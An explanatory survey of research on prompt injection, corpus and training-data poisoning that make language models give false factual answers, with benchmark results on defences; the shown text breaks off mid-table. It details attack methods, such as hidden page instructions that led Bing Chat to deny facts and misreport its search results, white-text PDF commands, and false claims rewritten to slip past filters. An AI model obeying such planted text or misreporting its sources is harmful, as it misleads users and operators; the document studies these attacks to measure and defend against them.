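# Prompt-injection and data-poisoning attacks that change a language model's factual answers

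## What it means to change a model's factual answer

A language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of all the text so far. Many people now ask these models factual questions, directly or through chatbots and search tools, which gives other people a motive to interfere with the answers. One way to interfere is to plant a false claim in the conversation, in a web page or document that the system looks up, or in the text the model was trained on.

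Two research communities study how a model's factual answers can be changed. Computer-security researchers started from prompt injection, which is the planting of text in a model's input to make it act against the intent of its user or operator. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form of this attack and listed disinformation among its uses. Question-answering researchers started by asking what a model does when text in its input contradicts what it learned in training. The two groups use different terms and often measure different things.

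Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to say that Mont Blanc, which is a little over 4,800 metres high, is 5,100 metres high. The attacker could argue with the chatbot, as a user, until it agrees. They could publish a web page for the chatbot's search to fetch, which either asserts the false figure or orders any model reading it to give that figure. Or they could spread the figure through documents that later end up in a model's training data. In each case the chatbot says "5,100 metres", so someone who sees only that answer cannot tell which method the attacker used.

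### Where a stated fact comes from

When a model is given no document, it answers from its weights, the numerical values adjusted during training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the standard example. A model that reads "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest". The facts a model can supply in this way are its parametric knowledge, and a test of that knowledge is called a closed-book test. The knowledge shows up only as a tendency to produce some continuations rather than others, and the weights contain no list of facts to check. It is also patchy. On six kinds of fact, the smallest Pythia model tested answered 13% of closed-book prompts correctly, and the largest answered 53%.

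The other source is the context, which is all the text the model reads when it answers, including the operator's instructions, the conversation, any documents and the results of any tools. Context has to be able to override the weights because facts change. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the football World Cup, where a model trained before the 2026 final will name Argentina as champions unless the prompt includes the news that Spain won. They also want models to withstand false statements in a prompt, which is difficult because a false statement can look just like a true correction.

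Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design that fills the context automatically. A search step fetches documents and the model answers from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built the original version. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. For each question x, a retriever scored the passages and kept the best few, and a generator then read the question joined to a passage z and wrote an answer y. In one variant the probability of an answer was

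p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages. Each passage contributes the weight that the retriever gives it, multiplied by the probability that the generator produces the answer after reading it.

Under this formula, a false page about Mont Blanc can change the model's answer to "5,100" only if it is retrieved with enough weight and makes that answer likely once retrieved. Later systems commonly paste several documents into a single context instead of averaging over separate readings, but a false page still has to be retrieved and still has to influence the answer.

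A model that retrieves documents can still answer from its weights. On one set of questions, the system that Lewis and colleagues built answered 11.8% correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. They also showed that an operator can update the system's answers by replacing the document collection, without retraining. This is a large part of RAG's appeal, but it also means that someone who can add documents to the collection can change the answers.

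A knowledge conflict occurs when the sources of an answer disagree, and Fouilhé and colleagues describe the usual three kinds. In a context-memory conflict, the weights favour 4,800 metres and a page in the context gives 5,100. In an inter-context conflict, two pages in the context disagree with each other. This is common even without an attacker. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) showed that Google can return contradictory pages for realistic, unambiguous questions. An intra-memory conflict lies within the weights, usually because the training data contained contradictory statements, and it shows when a model's answer changes with the phrasing of the question. Unlike an intra-memory conflict, a context-memory conflict can be partly controlled by adding context, according to *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026).

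### Four routes to the same wrong figure

Prompt injection is possible because a model has no separate channel for instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then trust the output as if the model kept the two apart. The model only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter uses a tool to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the tool to approve it. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate never interacts with the tool directly. Authors agree that planted commands like this count as prompt injection, but they disagree on whether a planted false claim with no command also counts.

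The access or control an attacker needs to change the Mont Blanc answer depends on the method of attack. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers by what they can control. Three of its categories apply here: access to the chat, control over a resource the model will read, and control over some of the training data.

A user who argues with the model needs only access to the chat. They insist that surveyors have remeasured the mountain, and the model changes its answer. The wrong height appears in their own conversation, so they are normally the person misled, and they may be honestly mistaken rather than an attacker. The effect normally ends with the conversation. Greshake and colleagues describe two complications. An attacker can trick someone else into pasting prepared text into a chat, in which case the victim didn't write the text. Some systems also keep a memory between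 sessions. In a test application that ran on GPT-4, the model stored part of a planted instruction to use a pirate accent in its memory, behaved normally after a reset, and followed the instruction again once the user asked it to read the last conversation. A stored false height could presumably return in the same way.

To use a page that merely states the false figure, an attacker needs control over something the system searches. This is called corpus poisoning, which means adding false documents to the collection, or to the part of the web, from which a system retrieves. In *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) class it as an attack on evidence. They also list related attacks on the search step itself, which either push a malicious document up the ranking or add "jamming" documents that keep good evidence out. Corpus poisoning exposes only users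 whose questions bring up the page. The effect lasts as long as the page stays in the index and ranks well, and the operator can end it by removing the page. The model may be working as intended throughout, since its job is to read sources and report what they contain. An attacker targeting the height of Mont Blanc has to compete with a great many pages that give the right figure, while for an obscure peak there might be no competing page.

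An attacker who plants an order in a page needs the same control over the same kind of resource as one who plants a false claim. The order does not have to be believable as a statement about mountains, but it works only if the model obeys a command that came from a document. A single order could direct the model to inflate every height it gives, whereas a false claim covers only what it asserts. An order can also be hidden from the user, since the version of Bing Chat that Greshake and colleagues tested sat in a browser sidebar and read all the text on the open page, visible or not. In most of their tests, the model kept following a planted instruction for the rest of the session. As with the false page, the model remains exposed for as long as it can read the page.

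The same technique could make the model ignore the question and advertise a hotel in Chamonix. That would be task-level manipulation, in which the attack replaces or redirects the model's task. Greshake and colleagues drew a similar distinction between a "malicious side task" and manipulation of the model's "exact primary task". When the model gives the wrong height, it still answers the user's question, so the user sees little sign of the attack.

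Training-data poisoning means adding false or slanted text to the data from which a model's weights are learned. The attacker has to act before or during training. Developers scrape much of this data from the public web, where outsiders can alter it. For example, NIST describes datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, where an attacker can buy some of the domains and replace their content. Later stages of training can also be poisoned, including those that use contributions from many people. If the model learns the figure of 5,100 metres, the error reaches everyone who uses the model or a product that runs on it, and no suspicious document appears in the context to reveal it. The error lasts as long as those weights are in use, and deleting the false pages after training does not remove it. But the training data also contains correct documents, so the attack may create an intra-memory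 conflict instead of fully replacing the correct figure.

Only this last route changes the model's weights. After the other three, the model should give its old answer again in a new conversation with no false page or stored memory.

### Facts, stances and beliefs

A tester can mark "5,100 metres" wrong by looking up the height, but many questions have no agreed answer to look up. France and Italy disagree about where their border crosses the summit of Mont Blanc, so a model that answers yes or no when asked whether the summit is wholly French takes a side. An attacker could push the model towards one government's view without making it state anything that a tester could show to be wrong using a reference work. Researchers studying such an attack have no correct answer to score against, so they have to measure which way the answers moved.

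Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, divides facts more finely into static facts, temporal facts that change with time, and disputable facts that depend on the viewpoint. The height of Mont Blanc is nearly static, but its ice cap changes it by a metre or two between surveys, so grading should allow a margin. In the experiments that Augenstein summarises, manipulated passages swayed models more on static facts than on facts that change regularly.

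A change in a model's stated answer also doesn't show that its belief has changed. A chatbot that says "5,100 metres" may be repeating a page, following an instruction or agreeing with a persistent user, and the answer looks the same in each case. Testing for a change in belief requires separate measurements, and most studies record only the stated answer.

### Counting a changed answer

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked trials in which the attacker's chosen outcome occurs. The rate depends heavily on which trials are included.

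Suppose a tester asks a model for the heights of 100 mountains and it gets 60 right. The tester then puts a false page about each mountain into the context, and the model gives the false figure for 30 of the mountains it had got right and 36 of the other 40. The attack success rate over all trials is 66%, but the pages overturned only 50% of the correct answers. The model also gave the false figure for 90% of the mountains it had not got right. That can mislead a user too, but it is a different failure, because a model that has no information about a mountain's height is arguably right to use a document that gives one. An answer therefore counts as flipped only if the model answered correctly before the attack.

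Fouilhé and colleagues show why this check is needed. They gave 31 models a false statement followed by a question on the same point, and for some relations the smaller models almost never produced the true answer. But the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models named the right author for 0% of the books even without the false statement, so their wrong answers about authors don't show that the statement overrode something they had learned. For national capitals and official languages, models above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the answers without the false statement, so there it was competing with answers the models could already give.

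In their results, larger models kept to the true answer more often, with a rank correlation of +0.53 over all relations. Some of this apparent resistance is probably just that larger models know more to begin with, since the correlation is weakest for the two relations that most of the models know well (+0.48 for capitals and +0.43 for official languages, against +0.77 to +0.81 for the other four). By contrast, on an earlier dataset, ConflictBank, larger models were more susceptible to knowledge conflicts than smaller ones of the same family, according to the summary in *MillStone* (2025).

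Filtering questions by what a model knows means that different models are tested on different questions. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) first collected closed-book answers, then kept only the questions on which the answer conflicted with the supplied document. Between 14% and 82% of questions remained, depending on the model and the question set. The paper studied models' failure to update from a real document, which is roughly the reverse of an attack, but the same problem affects comparisons of attack success rates across models.

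Even when a model knows a fact, the wording of the test can change its answer in a way that looks like an effect of the false claim. Using the same model and false statement, Fouilhé and colleagues changed the rate of true answers by 95 percentage points by rephrasing the question. In another test, they inserted an irrelevant passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question, and the rate at which one Pythia model gave the false answer rose from 29% to 93%. Similar padding had the opposite effect in several other model families. A careful baseline therefore uses the same question wording, with harmless text of the same length where the false page will go.

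### The first demonstrations

Greshake and colleagues had little of this in place when they tried to make a deployed chatbot state a falsehood. They hid instructions in the code of web pages, which they kept on their own machines to avoid exposing the public, and opened the pages beside Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. One instruction made the chatbot give wrong summaries. Another made it avoid *The New York Times* as a source, and it then searched for material that discredited the newspaper. A third made it deny that Albert Einstein won a Nobel Prize, and it also misreported its own search results. Greshake and colleagues note in a footnote that Bing Chat summarised the same article correctly without the instruction, which provides a rough baseline.

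The researchers did not report an attack success rate. They explained that measuring one in a live conversation would require knowing how often users' questions trigger the planted text and how consistent the manipulation stays over follow-up questions, which they left to later work. Their demonstrations of manipulated content relied on instructions to the model. They noted that malicious actors could instead flood the internet with disinformation until it dominated chatbots' summaries, which would require no instructions, but they did not test this.

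## False claims and injected instructions compared

A planted false claim might have produced the same wrong answers as the instructions Greshake and colleagues used, but a filter for commands would not have detected it. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) at Amazon compared the two kinds of attack directly in *Beyond Instruction Override*. One of their examples is a refund dispute on an online marketplace.

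The marketplace uses an AI agent, a language model that can call software tools, to settle disputes between buyers and sellers. A buyer has received a damaged item and wants a refund of $1,074.99, but the platform's order record allows only $899.99. The buyer can't edit the record but can submit evidence, which the agent has to read.

### Four kinds of planted text

The buyer could plant an instruction that replaces the task, such as one telling the agent to drop the dispute and email them the seller's home address. A defence could detect either the command, which looks out of place in a piece of evidence, or the agent's resulting action, which settling a refund never requires. Scoring is easy because a tester only has to check whether the agent sent the address.

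The buyer could also keep the task the same but dictate its result, by ordering the agent to refund $1,074.99. The agent still settles the dispute with the same tool, and only the amount changes. A filter can still detect the command, but checking which tools the agent uses won't reveal the attack. The tester now needs both the correct refund amount and a baseline run without the attack.

The text could instead drop the command and simply state that the authorised refund is $1,074.99. Again only the amount changes, and a tester would score the attack the same way. This version is much harder for a filter to detect, since evidence in a dispute normally consists of claims. But the agent can still catch the lie if the marketplace has told it to take the amount from the order record, because the record shows a different figure and the buyer has no authority over the amount.

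Now suppose a staff member asks the agent only to report why the buyer wants a refund, and the buyer has falsely claimed that the item arrived broken. The buyer is the right source for that question, so an agent that repeats the claim has done what it was asked. The system may have no record that contradicts the claim, and catching the lie takes independent evidence, such as a courier's photograph. This case is also hard to score, because the tester has to know whether the item was broken and then decide whether accurately reporting a lie counts as a failure.

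### Which of these count as prompt injection

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) defines prompt injection as input that makes a model deviate from its assigned task. It excludes attacks that only mislead the model with incorrect input, because these may do harm but don't change the underlying task. By that definition, the order to pay $1,074.99 would count as prompt injection and the statement that $1,074.99 is the authorised amount would not, though either could cost the marketplace the same $175.

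This boundary suits the defence that Jacob and colleagues propose, which splits the agent in two. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and passes data to a privileged model, which alone chooses the agent's actions. Instead of the text, the privileged model receives only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. None of these can hold a new command, so the attacker's commands can't reach the privileged model. In three case studies, the attack success rate fell to zero.

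A false claim, however, can easily be expressed as a number. In the shopping agent case study, the quarantined model gave each product review a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supported the product, and a score for relevance. A fake rave review would presumably earn a high score, just as a buyer's false refund total would pass as a valid decimal. An agent could therefore have an attack success rate of zero under this definition and still buy bad products because of fake reviews.

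Zhang and colleagues instead classify planted text by its source's authority. They call it an indirect prompt injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. This covers both the instruction to pay $1,074.99 and the false statement of the total, because the order record determines the amount. They use "misinformation" only for a false claim about a matter that the source does have authority over, such as the buyer's reason for wanting a refund.

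One argument for their definition is that wording is a poor guide to whether a text is an attack. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) give the example of a document that contains an instruction to send a completed report to an address. An agent is right to send the report if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but if the user asked for a summary, it should only describe the instruction. The definition by authority extends similar reasoning from commands to claims.

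Authority can be hard to judge, though. Two annotators checked 111 draft cases for the Amazon benchmark against three conditions. They agreed least often on the authority condition (84.7%), even though the researchers had designed the cases to make authority explicit.

Ordinary factual questions are harder still because users seldom name the source that should decide the answer. When someone asks a chatbot for the height of Mont Blanc, a hiking blog has no special authority, but the user hasn't ruled it out either. Zhang and colleagues left cases without a designated source out of their benchmark, but they do not claim that such cases fall outside prompt injection. PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false documents for retrieval, is one of these unclear cases because the operator chose the collection but not the forged documents.

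### Instructions that dictate the answer

Injected instructions that dictate an answer are the kind most similar to false claims, and models seem to follow them more readily than instructions to abandon the task. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models of the GPT-4 generation and earlier. Some of the planted commands pulled the model away from its task, some altered its response within the task, and some served a specific malicious aim. The first kind succeeded least often, especially with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo. Yi and colleagues suggest that a model may more easily accept a command that does not conflict with the user's request.

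Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, put simple sums such as 1 + 2 into PDF files as multiple-choice or true-or-false questions. They added a line telling the model to skip the question and give a particular answer, either in black text or in white text that a human reader would not see. On a single multiple-choice question, GPT-4o gave the dictated letter every time, whichever colour the line was, including "E" and "Z" when the options ran only from A to D.

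An answer of "Z" to 1 + 2 is fairly clear evidence that the model followed an instruction rather than accepted a false claim, because the question has no option Z. The model presumably also followed the instruction when the dictated letter was a valid option.

Other models were harder to steer. DeepSeek-V3 ignored the white text on this question but gave every letter specified in the black text. Of three models that reason at length before answering, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly whenever the line was in black, while DeepSeek-R1 gave the specified letter when it was one of the three wrong options but not when it was one of the two letters that weren't options. But on the true-or-false question, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 both answered that 1 + 2 = 3 was false when instructed to in black text. When Guo and colleagues added a request to ignore any instructions in the PDF that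 led to wrong answers, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered both questions correctly every time.

These results come from four very short problem sheets, and Guo and colleagues list single answers without success rates. In one set of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash called 1 + 2 = 3 false even without planted text, so its wrong answers under attack in those runs do not count as flipped by the attack.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested newer models on a much larger scale. They studied near-target prompt injection, their term for attacks that request a response closely resembling the legitimate one but containing an error or something harmful. In their example, a user wants a public announcement of a workshop that starts at 10 a.m. An attacker who can add text to the planning notes might order the model to print "HACKED", which abandons the task, or to write an otherwise accurate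 announcement that gives the time as 11 a.m.

To build such attacks, Gong and colleagues gave a language model the user's task, the source document and an acceptable answer. The model then wrote false versions of the answer, each paired with an instruction to give that false answer. For a question about what the adrenal gland produces for the sympathetic nervous system, the right answer is adrenaline and noradrenaline, and one planted instruction was to answer that the gland produces only adrenaline. A second model checked that each altered answer was wrong. Human experts later audited a sample and agreed with that model on 91.3% of the altered answers to language tasks.

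Each test inserted one instruction at a random point in the document and left the original text, including the correct information, in place. Gong and colleagues told most of the models in a system message that tool data was untrusted. They made three attempts per question, counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked, and excluded errors the model also made without the attack. For comparison, they drew three instructions per question from a set of 1,700 existing ones with fixed aims, such as advertising a brand of computer hardware.

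The table shows the share of questions on which at least one of the three attempts succeeded. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions that people typed into Google. Here, the questions were supplied with retrieved passages.

| Model | Fixed aim, all ten datasets | Altered answer, all ten datasets | Fixed aim, Natural Questions | Altered answer, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
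| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 2.0% | 21.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 0.0% | 36.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 12.0% | 35.0% |

Every model did worse against instructions that altered the answer, even Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection. With a single attempt, the overall rates for altered answers ranged from 3.7% to 27.1%, and each model's rate was still higher than its rate for three attempts with a fixed aim. Rates for instructions to give a harmful version of the answer fell in between, at 4.1% to 32.8% over three attempts.

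The comparison does not show what caused the gap. The model that wrote the near-target attacks was given the user's question and an acceptable answer, while the stock instructions were not tailored this way. An attacker preparing a web page would have to guess both. Some of the altered answers are also more incomplete than false. For example, one answer to a question about common symptoms of COVID-19 gives only the symptom found in severe cases.

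All of these attacks are still commands, so a model that learned to ignore every instruction in a document would resist them. But a document that stated the wrong time or hormone, with no instruction, could mislead it.

### The same harm by order and by false claim

To compare injected instructions with false claims fairly, a test must keep the harm the same and change only the planted text. Zhang and colleagues did this in 90 cases across three simulated workplaces. The agent works as a company's office assistant in 28 cases, maintains an open-source software project in 31, and settles marketplace disputes in 31. The attacker is an ordinary participant, such as a vendor or a buyer, who plants text in a document they control without knowing exactly what the user will ask. In every case, the user's request either determines the decision or identifies the record or procedure that does.

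For each case, the researchers wrote attacks aimed at up to six kinds of belief that could lead an agent to the same harmful act. The examples below are all meant to produce the inflated refund. The last two columns give the average success rate over five models, first with no defence and then with a filter that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it.

| Belief under attack | Planted text in the refund case | No defence | Filter |
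|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Orders a refund of $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Decision rule | Claims that policy adds the $175 repair cost to the refund | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | Claims that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | Claims that the system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Meaning of an observation | Claims that the $899.99 on display leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
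| Current state | Claims that the authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

An attack on the agent's objective is usually phrased as an order, and an attack on its understanding of the current state is usually phrased as a claim. But an attacker can also phrase the second kind as an order, for example by telling the agent to read $899.99 as the amount before repairs, so the comparison between orders and false claims is approximate.

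The five models were GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of Claude Sonnet, 4 and 4.5. Each faced 1,343 attacks on a single kind of belief and 90 that combined several, first without a defence and then with each of seven defences. An attack succeeded if the harmful change appeared in the agent's actions or output.

Without a defence, false claims about the current state succeeded slightly more often than attacks on the objective, at 18.6% against 15.0%. The difference could easily be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −3.4 to +10.9 percentage points. The evidence is firmer for false decision rules, which succeeded 6.2 points more often than attacks on the objective, with an interval from 2.0 to 10.4. Not every case supports all six kinds of attack, which makes the averages harder to compare. In the small sample of 37 cases that do, false claims about the current state succeeded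 21.8% of the time and attacks on the objective 9.4%.

In a dispute over a used camera, a false claim was more effective than an injected instruction. The buyer had measured the camera's faults, and platform policy treated such measurements as decisive. None of the five models complied when the seller's evidence contained an order to deny the refund. Three denied it when the evidence instead contained an invented report from the manufacturer's service centre that the camera had passed its tests.

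### Why defences stopped the orders and missed the claims

The filter in the table is one component of DRIFT, a defence that uses a language model to remove instructions that conflict with the user's request. It reduced the success rate of attacks on the objective from 15.0% to 2.4%, but of false claims about the current state only from 18.6% to 12.1%. With the filter, false claims succeeded 9.7 points more often than attacks on the objective (interval 5.9 to 14.0), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

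The difference arose at the filter. In logs for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the objective, but only 26% to 34% of those that misstated the current state or the meaning of an observation. The false claims that got past it worked about as well as they had with no defence. To check whether the attacks on the objective had simply been worded more suspiciously, the researchers rewrote the attacks, over up to three rounds, to evade a separate detector. The detector's catch rate fell from 98.9% to 74.3% for attacks on the objective and from 66.3% to 31.9% for false claims about the current state, so the claims remained much harder to detect. After DRIFT's filter, the rewritten attacks on the objective succeeded 2.4% of the time and the rewritten claims 9.8%.

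The agents were also less suspicious of claims. Zhang and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, label how the two agents responded without a defence. When the agents openly rejected an attack on their objective, Sonnet 4.5 described the planted text as manipulative 69.2% of the time and GLM-5 did so 37.5% of the time. Both agents described planted text this way least often when it made a claim about the current state or the meaning of an observation. But in about 99% of all runs where an agent openly rejected planted text, it cited the authority that the task had designated. An agent could therefore reject a false refund total by relying on the order record, without recognising the total as an attack.

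The other defences mostly follow the same pattern. The table below shows the results for the two kinds of attack, the average over all attacks, and the share of normal tasks the agents completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | Method | Attacks on the objective | False claims about current state | All attacks | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.0% | 18.6% | 17.0% | 95.3% |
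| Spotlighting | Marks off text that comes from tools | 12.7% | 18.9% | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 6.3% | 15.8% | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, filter only | Removes suspected injections | 2.4% | 12.1% | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, full | Adds a planned tool sequence and checklist | 2.5% | 11.4% | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Checks tool calls against a generated policy | 12.4% | 18.1% | 15.4% | 74.9% |
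| ARGUS | Requires evidence for each action that changes something | 8.1% | 12.3% | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks the origin of each value | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Spotlighting made no real difference to false claims about the current state. It helps a model tell outside text from its instructions, but the agent expects to find facts about a dispute in outside text. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and with what values. But paying a refund is part of the task, and the amount has to come from material the agent reads along the way, so Progent blocked only 6% to 8% of the harmful calls that agents attempted in the logged runs.

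CaMeL treated injected instructions and false claims alike because it does not depend on recognising either. It requires important values, such as a refund amount or a message's recipient, to come from fields the operator has marked as trusted. This reduced the attack success rate to 1.3%, but the agents then completed only 13.3% of their normal tasks, so some of the apparent security may reflect how little they got done. Tracking a value's origin also can't establish whether the value is true, so it offers no protection when the trusted source contains the error.

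Zhang and colleagues adapted all of these systems to their own agent and wrote CaMeL's policies themselves, so the original versions might do better or worse. They also tried a prompt that told the agent which sources outrank others in each workplace. The prompt reduced the success rate to 7.2% for attacks on the objective and 11.6% for false claims about the current state, and the agents still completed 99.3% of their normal tasks. They caution that these results may overstate how well such prompts work elsewhere, because the prompt contains the same principle they used to build the cases.

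### From agents' actions to factual answers

The Amazon benchmark scores what an agent does and writes during a business task, not its answers to factual questions, and the agent can always consult a source that settles the matter. When agents openly rejected planted text, they mostly did so by checking the order record. A chatbot user who asks about an obscure mountain may have no equivalent record. Researchers have tested some defences against both kinds of attack on factual questions, including chain-of-defensive-thought, which prompts a model to examine its sources before it answers.

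The closest thing to a stated answer in the benchmark is the text that agents write, such as an email or a note explaining how they resolved a dispute. The harm lies in such text in 38 of the 90 cases, and in a specific setting or value, such as an amount or a permission, in the other 52. Without a defence, false claims about the current state succeeded more often than attacks on the objective for settings and values (23.3% against 9.4%), but less often for written text (12.7% against 22.9%). An attacker who wants an undefended model to write something false may therefore succeed more often by injecting an instruction than by making a false claim.

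A filter seems to reverse the advantage that attacks on the objective have over false claims about the current state. In the office assistant's cases, most of which involve written text, attacks on the objective succeeded 19.2% of the time without a defence, compared with 10.7% for false claims. With DRIFT's filter, the rates fell to 1.8% and 5.6%.

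## Experiments with false passages and arguments in the prompt

For most factual questions, a model has no authoritative record to check, such as the order record in a refund dispute. To study how models answer these questions, researchers remove the tools and the search step. They ask a model a question without a document and record its answer, then add a passage that contradicts the answer to the prompt and ask again. If the model's answer for the height of Mont Blanc changes from about 4,800 metres to 5,100, the passage probably caused the change.

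This is only probable, because unrelated text can also change an answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues that gave six models an irrelevant passage before a question they could otherwise answer. The models did not give the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases.

The design lets researchers vary one feature of a passage at a time. Because the false passage is already in the prompt, the success rates don't account for the chance that a search would fail to retrieve it.

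### From swapped names to fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated the creation of false passages in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021). They took questions whose answers were names, dates or numbers, and replaced the answer wherever it appeared in the accompanying passage. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in April 1917. The model in their example still answers "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War.

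Most of their models were versions of T5, a Google language model, which they had trained to answer questions from a passage. They counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

M = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

Here p(original) is the share of questions on which the model kept the old answer, and p(substitute) is the share on which it adopted the new one. The ratio excludes all other answers. If a model keeps the old answer on 20 of 100 questions, adopts the new one on 50 and gives some other answer on 30, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%.

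Stray answers were common. A model trained on Natural Questions rarely adopted the substitute more than half the time and kept the original answer up to 20% of the time. A model trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, kept the original up to 75% of the time. The ratio rose with model size, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

Longpre and colleagues were worried about models that ignore updated documents, so they counted "Germany" as the error and "Taiwan" as the correct answer. They nearly eliminated the error by training models on altered passages. This training would presumably also make a model easier to mislead with a false document.

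Later experiments by Xie and colleagues (2024) suggested the opposite. Models given fluent passages written to support a false answer gave that answer about 96% of the time when no other source was present, according to Jeripity Venkata, who attributes the difference to the passages' coherence. When a program swaps one name, the rest of the passage still fits the true answer. Some swaps are also absurd. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) cites one that made "Heartbreak Hotel" the answer to a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving.

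Coherence is a plausible explanation, but these two studies can't establish it because they used different models as well as different passages. Longpre and colleagues tested models that had been trained on one of the question sets, and those models gave their old answers most often on questions they had seen in training.

In a more direct comparison, Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a one-line false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim. The probability of the false answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 0.19 and by as much as 0.57. Length alone may explain the rise in the Pythia models, where irrelevant padding had a similar effect. In the model families where padding often lowered the probability, the supporting content probably mattered.

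### Measuring how far an answer moves

A count of changed answers misses any movement that stops short of a change. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, instead compared the probabilities a model gives to all possible answers with and without a passage. Their persuasion score for a passage c and a question q is

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) · log [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

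where the sum runs over the possible answers a. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the passage changes nothing.

Suppose a model gives "5,100 metres" a probability of 0.1 and "4,800 metres" a probability of 0.9. After it reads a false page, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With logarithms to base 2, the score is

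0.8 · log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 · log₂(0.2/0.9) = 2.40 − 0.43 = 1.97 bits

Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 1.36 nats for the same change.

The score depends on how sure the model was beforehand. If the false height's probability had started at 0.01 and still ended at 0.8, the score would be 4.60 bits, although the model's final answer would be the same. If it had risen only from 0.01 to 0.4, the score would be 1.70 bits, but the model's most likely answer would still be 4,800 metres, so the page would be a failure in a count of changed answers.

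However, the score doesn't measure which way the answers moved. A passage that pushes the model towards a third height, or raises the probability it gives the right one, can score as highly as a successful attack. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) proposed a targeted persuasion score that measures how far a passage shifts the model's answers towards a chosen distribution. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution of answers into another. This makes the targeted score suitable for attacks that aim for one particular wrong answer.

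Du and colleagues calculated their score for six Pythia models on 122 kinds of fact, with 600 short statements for each kind. To save computing time, they used only the probabilities of the answer's first token. Statements that mentioned the subject of the question were more persuasive than statements that didn't. On yes-or-no questions, assertive statements (such as those starting with "Definitely") were more persuasive than plain ones.

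They also compared the score with one model's answers. On open-ended questions, for 59% of the kinds of fact, passages that swayed the model's answer had significantly higher scores than those that didn't. On yes-or-no questions, this was true for only 34%. The model's answers therefore still need to be checked, even when a passage has a high persuasion score.

### Recent models and a single false sentence

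Jeripity Venkata tested five more recent models on 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset made up mainly of facts about films, books and other creative works. The questions fell into three equal groups based on how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, a program picked a false answer of the same type and put it into one confident sentence.

In one version, the prompt contained the false sentence followed by the question. In another, the conversation already included the model's own answer, and the user then said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and asked again. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer for the least and most viewed subjects.

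| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, well known | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
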